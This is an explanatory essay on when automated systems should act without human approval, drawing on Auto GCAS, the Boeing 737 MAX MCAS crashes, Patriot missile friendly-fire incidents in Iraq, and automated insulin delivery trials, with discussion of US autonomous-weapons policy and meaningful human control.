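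The team measured danger in seconds, because the danger at a given height depends on speed and dive angle. They defined *available reaction time* as the interval between the start of the recovery and the last moment when it could have started safely. The first runs left at least four seconds, so that the crew could still pull out if the system did nothing. For runs that imitated real accidents, the team cut this to three seconds, then two, then 1.5, and stopped earlier if the crew grew uncomfortable. Staff in a control room watched altitude, dive angle and speed, and could order the pilot to abort.

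Aiming an aircraft at a mountain tests only whether the system fails to act when it should. To look for false actions, the team planned separate flights, some structured and some free, followed by an assessment under operational conditions. They also measured how much error came from the navigation data, the terrain map and the autopilot. These measurements matter because a larger safety margin allows for worse data but also starts the pull-up earlier, when the pilot may have been about to pull up anyway. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the tests eventually took 141 flight hours and included about 1,600 automatic recoveries.

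The highest official count comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), whose *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count, from when the latest confirmed save dated from July 2020, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. According to Asia Times, the Air Force Safety Center reviews each claimed save, which can take up to three months.

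AFRL also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies an airworthy F-16 into the ground. Confirming that figure would require a count of F-16s that hit the ground with the system working, as well as a count of saves. Weighing the saves against the system's drawbacks would also require a count of needless pull-ups. Many F-16s flew for years without Auto GCAS because older models had analogue flight controls that could not run the software. In 2001 a test pilot, Major Aaron George, and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, died in a jet that lacked the system. A later commander of George's squadron said in an article published by Air Force Reserve Command that it could have saved them. Auto GCAS also does not prevent collisions between aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a separate system for that.

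### How MCAS worked

MCAS had a much less dramatic purpose. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), trace its origins to 2011, when Boeing, competing with Airbus, chose to put larger, more efficient engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers had to mount the engines further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

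US rules require the control column to respond smoothly in a tight, high-speed test turn. In the 737 MAX, pilots pulling back on the column felt the resistance decrease. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

The final Indonesian report on the first crash, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), describes MCAS as Boeing delivered it. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and the reading passed a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS calculated how far to push the nose down and then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. When the angle of attack fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

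Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with a switch on the control column. Doing so also reset MCAS, and if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing had assumed pilots would use the switch to fully rebalance the aircraft each time.

Boeing had also removed a simpler way of stopping the stabiliser. On other 737s, pulling back on the column, a pilot's natural reaction to a dropping nose, cut off any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. But MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that cut-off whenever MCAS was active.

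### A scope that grew during development

MCAS was much weaker at first. Dominic Gates and Mike Baker traced its development in *The Seattle Times* in 2019. The first version activated only when the angle of attack and the g-force were both high, a combination that airline passengers almost never experience, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights revealed poor handling near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds. It dropped the g-force requirement because a slow approach to a stall produces no high g-force. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed. This limit applied to each movement and not to the total, since MCAS could act again after each reset.

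Each change had an engineering reason. But the g-force requirement had also been an independent check on the angle-of-attack sensor. It would have prevented a faulty sensor from activating MCAS in level flight, and removing it allowed a single bad reading to do so.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the extension of MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training requirements did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported in 2019 that Boeing had given separate groups fragments of information about MCAS. The panel believed that the FAA would probably have demanded a special paper on this new use of the stabiliser if it had known the full details. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower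 the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots move with the column.

In 2012, years before the extension, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House committee staff, Boeing's engineers repeatedly cited the finding in internal documents, but Boeing never shared it with the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

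Boeing disputes that it hid MCAS. In a 2020 letter to the committee, it wrote that employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, by name and as new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS but object to how Boeing presented it. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, employees feared that emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", and they agreed to use the name MCAS only inside the company. To outsiders, they would describe the function as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also moves the stabiliser.

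### What the pilots knew

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the 737 MAX without simulator training. In March 2016 it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later explained that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft and leave out details of its systems. That rule is reasonable for a system that pilots never have to deal with, but Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS when it failed.

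Pilots knew about the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Their training linked these switches to a fault called runaway stabiliser, and Boeing expected them to recognise a faulty MCAS as a case of it. But MCAS moved the stabiliser in separate bursts, and KNKT considered that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for the normal operation of the speed trim system.

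On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not detect the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker ran the whole way, vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. MCAS also pushed the nose down repeatedly, until the crew stopped MCAS with the cutout switches. According to The Independent, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit as a passenger helped them solve the problem. After landing, the crew reported several faults but did not mention the stick shaker or the switches.

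The next morning the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted. The speeds and altitudes on the captain's display differed from those on the first officer's. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the first officer spent more than a minute finding it. During this time, air traffic controllers kept giving them new headings.

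By KNKT's timeline, MCAS pushed the nose down 26 times in the last six and a half minutes. The captain held the aircraft through the first 21, mostly by pressing the switch for several seconds each time. Each correction seemed to work but also reset MCAS. He then handed control to the first officer, whose presses were shorter. Within a minute the stabiliser had moved almost to its nose-down limit, and the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force. Neither pilot had identified a runaway stabiliser, and the aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

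MCAS was not the only cause. KNKT listed nine contributing factors, and its criticisms included maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). But the previous crew's success does not show that the accident crew should have coped, because the previous crew had an extra pilot who did not have to fly the aircraft or run a checklist.

In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that when Boeing tested how pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation, it simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real failure, the broken sensor would also set off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts. Boeing was relying on pilots as a safeguard against a bad sensor, but these extra alerts made it harder for them to work out what was wrong. The board recommended that manufacturers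 account for the combined effect of all the alerts on pilots.

### The second crash and the limits of a stop switch

Boeing issued a bulletin to pilots eight days after the Lion Air crash, and the FAA followed with an emergency directive the next day. Neither mentioned MCAS by name. Boeing described the system to airlines in a further message on 10 November.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators, the left angle-of-attack reading had jumped to about 75 degrees while the right stayed near 15. MCAS pushed the nose down. This crew did use the cutout switches, less than two minutes after the fault began.

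The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in a nose-down position. Without the motor, the pilots could move it only by turning a wheel by hand, and the first officer reported that this did not work. The aircraft was flying very fast, and at high speed air pressure on the tail makes the wheel harder to turn. About two and a half minutes later, electric trim worked again, so someone had presumably turned the switches back on. The crew made two brief nose-up corrections. Five seconds after the second, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crew never regained control.

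Stopping a machine is therefore not always enough. The cutout switches were independent of the software and worked as designed, but a crew had to use them before MCAS had moved the stabiliser too far, or first use the electric motor to move it back.

### Comparing two sensors

In both crashes the second sensor was working, and comparing the two readings would have exposed the fault. Suppose each sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000, and that their faults are independent. A system that relies on one sensor acts wrongly on one flight in 100,000. If it acts only when both sensors agree, it acts wrongly only when both fail on the same flight and in a similar way, which happens on at most one flight in 10 billion.

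Using two sensors makes the system unavailable more often. When they disagree, the software cannot determine which is right, so the safe response is to switch the function off. With the same figures, that happens on about one flight in 50,000. The trade-off is worthwhile for MCAS because pilots rarely fly the manoeuvres it was built for. A function that an aircraft cannot do without needs at least three sensors, so that the software can reject a faulty reading that disagrees with the other two.

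The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that sensors fail independently. Ice can block several sensors at once, as it did on Air France Flight 447, and one careless workshop could miscalibrate both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors. If both sensors are wrong in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the error. The original MCAS's g-force requirement partly addressed this problem, because whatever damages an angle-of-attack sensor is unlikely to create a false g-force reading as well.

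### The redesign, condition by condition

After the first crash, Boeing redesigned how MCAS uses its angle-of-attack sensors. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 with new software and new training, which together address all four conditions.

The software now compares the readings from both sensors, and MCAS does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up. This change alone would probably have prevented both crashes, because the readings differed by 21 degrees in one and about 60 in the other.

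Boeing also limited MCAS to acting once each time the angle of attack rises too high, so a reading that stays high can no longer trigger repeated movements that add up. Boeing kept the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

The software also limits the total movement so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column, which makes the action reversible in practice. In the original version, pilots could reverse each movement only while they had enough height and strength and had kept up with reversing the earlier ones.

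The stop control is still the same pair of switches, but pilots now know more about it. Manuals now describe MCAS, pilots practise its failure in a simulator, and an alert warns them when the sensor readings differ. Boeing had meant the earlier aircraft to have that alert, but it did not work on many of them, including the one that crashed in Indonesia. Of the four repairs, this is the one to rely on least, because the Ethiopian crew knew about the switches, used them and still crashed.

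Power alone does not explain why MCAS failed. Auto GCAS can roll a fighter upright and pull 5 g, which is far more violent than moving a stabiliser a few degrees. But it does this once, when the alternative is a crash, and usually gives the pilot more height and time, whereas a false MCAS movement reduced both. The comparison is limited because Auto GCAS has had far fewer flights in which to fail than the world's airliners have, and because fighter pilots have ejection seats.

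| Condition | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the crashes | MCAS after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable inputs | Navigation data and a stored map, with measured errors and integrity checks | One angle-of-attack sensor, with no cross-check | Two sensors; no action if they disagree |
| Narrow scope | One recovery, at the last usable moment, though a violent one | Grew to cover low speeds, larger movements and unlimited repeats | Still covers low speeds, but one limited movement each time |
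| Reversible action | Usually; the aircraft gains height and the pilot takes over again | Only while pilots had height, time and strength to correct it | Yes; pilots can overcome it with the column |
| Stop control | Pilot override | Cutout switches that worked but left the stabiliser out of position; pilots had not heard of MCAS | The same switches, with alerts, manuals and simulator training |

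## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, batteries of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. Patriot crews were in principle better placed to intervene than pilots of the 737 MAX, because they could stop a launch before it happened, while the pilots could only correct a movement that MCAS had already made.

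### How a Patriot battery fires

A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sits. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The radar detects and tracks an object, and a computer compares the track with stored criteria for aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signal, so it threatens the battery itself.

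One of the computer's criteria is whether the object answers an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) challenge. The battery sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed doesn't reply either. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted form of IFF called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1.

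Patriot can run in two modes, which differ only at the decision step.

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radar detects and tracks the object | The same |
| Sense-making | Computer classifies the track; crew adds any outside information | The same |
| Decision | Nothing fires unless the crew authorises it | The system fires unless the crew halts it |
| Action | Missile steers itself to the target; crew can abort it in flight | The same |

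Semi-automatic and automatic modes are roughly levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the crew is confused, distracted or slow, a launch can go ahead in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began studying Patriot in the late 1970s. He thinks near-total automation suited Safeguard, which would have fired only in a nuclear war. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are harder to identify. The early studies found that Patriot's rules worked poorly on unusual or ambiguous tracks. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

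That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to fight Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but there was no accident, and the Army came to trust the automatic mode. It then cut crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, so his account is one in which he turned out to be right, but the official inquiries support much of it.

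### The loss of Tornado ZG710

ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's board of inquiry found. A Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles picked up the aircraft, and a symbol on the crew's screen identified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge, got no reply, and the crew launched. The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, soon after it had begun its descent, and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

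The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Under the criteria, the missing IFF reply also counted against the aircraft. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. Mode 4 had worked when ground staff tested it before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the equipment answered any challenge during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

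The battery's computer also had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes might not have saved the Tornado, since a power failure could have disabled Mode 1 as well. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic. The board thought that picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

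The crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their rules of engagement, which let them fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, so in practice the computer's classification worked as a recommendation to launch. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

Accounts differ on how much the crew did. The Ministry of Defence describes them as launching the missile, which fits the semi-automatic mode. Hawley implies that the battery was in automatic mode, in which case the crew only had to let the launch go ahead. They could have prevented the launch in either mode.

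### What the veto was worth

A minute might have been long enough to ask someone with a fuller view of the situation, but this crew could do so only through a radio relay. They could also challenge the aircraft by IFF, but this gave them no new information because the computer had already used the lack of a reply to classify the track.

Suppose, using invented figures, that for every real anti-radiation missile, 100 friendly aircraft fly a path that fits the criteria, and that IFF has failed on ten of them. The computer ignores the 90 that reply and raises alerts for the other ten and the missile, so each alert has a 1 in 11 chance of being real. Challenging all 11 again does not change this, because the same ten aircraft fail to reply. If the crew can instead consult an independent picture of air traffic that identifies nine of the ten, the false alerts fall by 90%, leaving one friendly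 aircraft and the missile.

Training made a veto even less likely. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises taught them to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. The Army's own inquiry criticised the training for favouring "rote drills" over critical thinking. The general who commissioned a later review complained in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* of "unwarranted trust in automation". Automation bias may well have played a part, but the crew that fired on the Tornado had nothing on their screens that contradicted the computer, unlike the students who followed wrong advice in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, who often had the contradicting readings in front of them.

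Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. In the Tornado case, I think even an excellent crew would have needed another source of information or a reason to wait.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, attributed the problem partly to how far coalition flights outnumbered Iraqi missiles. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the war, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Two of the 11 targets the batteries engaged were friendly aircraft, although this amounted to only about one wrong engagement per 20,000 sorties. The board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

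### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any missile was fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could then classify a track and select it for engagement, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In early April, radar interference created a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer overseeing engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor, a newer type called PAC-3, switched on its own seeker as it neared the expected target and found an F/A-18 instead. The pilot, whom Arms Control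 Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

Standby was a kind of stop control, preventing the launchers from firing as long as they stayed in it. But with the batteries in automatic, one command both prepared the launchers and released the shot. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic or forgot under pressure. A separate command to fire would have let him decide whether to fire after the launchers were ready.

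An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight, which it held he had enough evidence to do. Hawley calls this hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew even knew they had hit an F/A-18. The board's finding is less persuasive because the director had not realised that his order would cause a launch. While the missile was in flight, he had to work out that it had been launched, that its target was false and that he should destroy it.

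### The case for automatic fire

The opposing argument is that human control can be too slow for the threat Patriot was there to meet. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too brief for a person to control each step. In a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive together, a crew that insists on approving each shot will fall behind, so too little trust in the machine can also lead to deaths.

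Patriot's record against real missiles in 2003 supports this. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, since permission would often have come too late. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one.

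Whether a veto helps depends on how many alerts are real. Suppose a crew vetoes half of all false tracks and mistakenly vetoes one in 20 real missiles. The first column below is based on the war's nine missiles and two wrong engagements, and the second on a hypothetical mass attack.

| | Iraq, 2003 | Mass attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real missiles | 9 | 500 |
| False tracks | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong launches the veto prevents | 1 | 1 |
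| Real missiles the veto lets through | About 0.5 | 25 |

The veto may be worth having in the first case, depending on what the missiles carry and where they land, but it is disastrous in the second. The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

The argument for automatic fire covers ballistic missiles, but the system had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The crew had a minute to decide in that case, and the supposed missile threatened their own radar. The F/A-18 is a harder case because the system classified the false track as a ballistic missile, the type of target for which automatic fire makes most sense. But software could also check such a track by requiring a second radar to confirm it, much as the redesigned MCAS requires two sensors to agree. Other sensors observed at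 least eight of the nine real engagements, so confirmation was physically possible. According to the Defense Science Board, the coalition lacked the communication links and the ability to match one system's tracks with another's.

The board recommended more operator oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful because, like Bainbridge, he doubts that people are good at monitoring automated systems. By 2017 the Army had added oversight to the firing sequence and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it had not lengthened training much, and tests of new software still produced incidents like those of 2003. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns to support a theory that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents, which would make more vigilant crews only part of the remedy.

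### What US policy requires

US air defences already had to operate under "positive human control" before 2003. Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the phrase and that, in practice, it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains its categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same while a person watches and can step in. By these definitions, switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic changes it from a semi-autonomous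 weapon to an operator-supervised autonomous one.

The directive requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require constant control. The US government told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, points out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. It requires proposals for such weapons to go through a demanding review by senior officials, unless the weapons qualify for an exemption.

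One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend occupied bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle manually. It reflects the view that automatic fire is justified in these limited circumstances. But operators need enough time and information to supervise effectively, and the exemption would be hard to defend for a crew as isolated as the one that shot down the Tornado. Human Rights Watch (2023) has urged the department to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent.

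The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, but does not specify how much time or what information this requires.

Military doctrine is also moving towards supervision. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, guidance approved in April 2026 foresees AI, rather than people, initiating actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both may be true, since the guidance describes the future and the reply describes current practice. Moving from current practice to what the guidance foresees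 would be the same change as switching Patriot to automatic.

### Making human control measurable

Critics of autonomous weapons often ask for *meaningful human control*, which requires more than a nominal veto. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, credit the campaign group Article 36 with introducing the term in 2013. It soon became a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but it still has no agreed definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective.

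According to Liu and Xu, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the idea more precise by setting two conditions. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons for and against it, and the person who acts must own that process. The Tornado's destruction clearly fails the first condition. The aircraft was friendly and flying the published route home, which was an overwhelming reason not to fire, but the people deciding never received that information. The second condition is harder to apply. Programmers chose the criteria, commanders wrote the rules of engagement, and trainers taught the crew to trust the result, so the crew owned very little of the process that they completed.

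Liu and Xu report another definition that is more useful to an engineer, in which people have meaningful control if they can make informed choices in time to influence what the system does. An examiner can measure both time and information. For time, the examiner can compare how long a crew has before launch with how long they need to obtain and understand the evidence. If a call to headquarters takes 90 seconds and the crew has 60, the veto fails however skilled they are. For information, the examiner can list what the crew consults and cross out everything the computer used in its classification. Almost nothing would have remained on the list for the battery that shot down the Tornado.

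The most direct way to test a crew's veto is to show the crew a mixture of real and false tracks, then measure the share of false tracks it vetoes and the share of real ones it vetoes by mistake. A crew that vetoes 5% of each adds delay but no judgement. In drills that contain only real tracks, a crew that vetoes nothing scores perfectly, so a unit can pass years of drills without anyone learning whether its veto works.

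Such tests will overstate how well crews perform if the crews know they are being tested. The general who commissioned the Army's review described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A fair test would introduce the false track without warning at some point in those 24 hours, and the crew would have the same communications equipment as in real operations.

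## Automated insulin delivery

A Patriot crew decides on a handful of launches in a war, whereas an automated insulin pump can change its user's dose every five minutes, day and night. Nobody could approve each change. Doctors and regulators trusted these pumps with more of the work in stages, starting with the action that is easiest to undo.

Insulin lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood, and people with type 1 diabetes make too little to survive. Without insulin, glucose rises and, over several hours, acids can build up in the blood, a condition called *ketoacidosis* that can be fatal. Too much insulin lowers glucose so far that it can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness, sometimes within an hour. The usual glucose target is 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), or 70 to 180 mg/dL. Trials report *time in range*, the share of the day a person spends within those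 limits.

### From glucose reading to dose

A small sensor under the skin handles sensing by measuring glucose in the fluid around the cells. Its readings can lag up to 15 minutes behind blood glucose, the endocrinologist Vandhna Sharma explains in WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026). Partly because of this lag, sense-making includes forecasting glucose levels. The software in one current pump predicts them 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's announcement, *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID*.

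The decision is how much insulin to give. A pump delivers it as a slow background flow and as larger single doses, called boluses, for meals and high readings. Many manufacturers keep their algorithms secret, but the core of a correction is simple:

dose = (predicted glucose − target) / sensitivity − insulin still active

Sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose. If the forecast is 13.5 mmol/L, the target is 6 and the sensitivity is 2.5, the person needs 3 units. If 1 unit from an earlier dose is still working, the pump gives 2. Without that subtraction, the software would detect high glucose every five minutes and order the full correction each time, long before the first dose had taken effect. A motor then carries out the action by pushing insulin through a fine tube under the skin.

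### Why a pause is safer than a dose

Insulin from a pump takes 10 to 20 minutes to start working, peaks after about an hour and lasts for several more hours. Because of this delay, the pump's two basic actions, pausing and dosing, have very different consequences when done by mistake.

In the same example, the person's background flow is 1 unit an hour, and 10 grams of carbohydrate raise her glucose by 2.5 mmol/L. A needless two-hour pause leaves her 2 units short, so her glucose ends up about 5 mmol/L higher than it should be. The pump can restart within minutes and make up the missing insulin. If the sensor instead reads 15 mmol/L when her glucose is really 6, the formula gives a dose of 3.6 units, enough to lower her glucose by 9 mmol/L, which is more than the 6 she has. Nothing can remove that insulin, so she has to eat about 36 grams of sugar to offset it, which she can do only if she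 is awake.

The pump can correct a mistaken pause by restarting the background flow of insulin, but a person has to correct a mistaken dose. Some experimental systems also carry glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, which would let the machine counteract a mistaken dose itself. A pause is reversible only for a while, because restarting the background flow will not cure ketoacidosis once it has set in.

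### Widening the scope one step at a time

Pumps gained new functions in a partly planned order. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) describes an early roadmap that started with suspending insulin at low glucose, then added prediction, then moved to systems that need the user's help only with meals and activity, and finally to systems that need very little help. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same progression from the user's side, and the table below adapts its version.

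| Stage | What the machine may do | What the user still manages |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend when low | Stop insulin after glucose crosses a limit | High glucose, meals, exercise, faulty equipment |
| Suspend on a prediction | Stop insulin before glucose gets there | The same |
| Hybrid | Also increase insulin | Meals, exercise, faulty equipment |
| No meal announcement | Also give enough insulin to cover meals | Exercise, changes in sensitivity, faulty equipment |

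On their own, the earliest automated pumps could only stop insulin delivery. In ASPIRE In-Home (2013), Bergenstal and colleagues gave a pump and a sensor to 247 people who were prone to low glucose at night, and switched on automatic suspension for about half of them. Over three months, the people with suspension averaged 1.5 night-time lows a week, compared with 2.2 for the others. Four people in the comparison group had a low severe enough to need someone else's help, compared with none in the suspension group. The trial measured long-term average glucose rather than time in range, and that average hardly changed, so the suspensions had not simply replaced lows with highs.

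A pump that suspends insulin on a prediction will sometimes pause for a low that would not have happened. Designers could accept these false actions because each one does so little harm. In the PROLOG trial (Forlenza et al., 2018), 103 people used predictive suspension for three weeks and went without it for another three. They spent 2.6% of the time below 3.9 mmol/L with the feature and 3.2% without it, and their average glucose did not rise.

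However, a machine that can only withhold insulin does almost nothing about high glucose. The review *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* summarises a trial in 38 children that compared a hybrid system against both predictive suspension and an ordinary pump with a sensor. The hybrid added 8 percentage points of time in range for preschoolers and 15 for older children compared with the ordinary pump, and 6 and 14 points compared with predictive suspension. Predictive suspension therefore added only 2 points for preschoolers and 1 point for older children over the ordinary pump.

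### Letting the machine add insulin

Hybrid systems can raise the insulin dose as well as lower it, so they can deliver too much, and a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. They leave the largest doses, those for meals, to the user, who *announces* each meal by entering its carbohydrate content, usually before eating. The pump then gives a bolus.

Tauschmann and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, assigned 86 people aged six and over to either a hybrid system or a pump and sensor without automation for 12 weeks. All of them had average glucose above the recommended level. According to a table of trials in the review *Closed-loop systems*, the hybrid group gained 10.8 percentage points of time in range over the comparison group, or about two and a half hours a day. They also spent slightly less time too low, by 0.8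 percentage points. Nobody had a severe low. The only case of ketoacidosis was in the hybrid group, but the trial was too small and short to measure how often it occurs. The result for lows is more informative, since a machine allowed to add insulin might easily have caused more of them.

Trials also covered a wider range of ages. The same table lists gains of 8.7 points for 74 children aged one to seven and 8.6 points for 37 adults aged 60 or more. Evidence from one group may not apply to another. A toddler, for example, needs tiny doses and cannot report feeling strange. There had been little testing in pregnancy before *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy* (2025), a trial that enrolled women before the fourteenth week at 14 centres in Canada and Australia. *Tubeless automated insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in children and adults* (Wilmot, Beltrand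 and colleagues, 2026) compared automation with injections in people whose average glucose was high, with funding from the pump's manufacturer, Insulet.

### Meals without an announcement

People forget to enter meals into the system, and when they remember, they misjudge the carbohydrates in them. A system that worked without this input would spare them the work and the errors, but it would have to give large doses of insulin based on its own inference that someone had eaten.

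The best current evidence on going without meal announcements is the CLOSE IT trial, reported in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 73 adults used an open-source system and announced meals for 12 weeks. For the next 12 weeks, 36 of them, chosen at random, stopped announcing meals while the other 37 continued. At the end, those who had stopped spent 66% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 69% for those who continued. After adjustment for each group's starting level, time in range was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements (95% confidence interval: 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher). A conference abstract, *Closed Loop Open SourcE In Type 1 diabetes trial (CLOSE IT)*, reports no significant difference in time spent with glucose too low.

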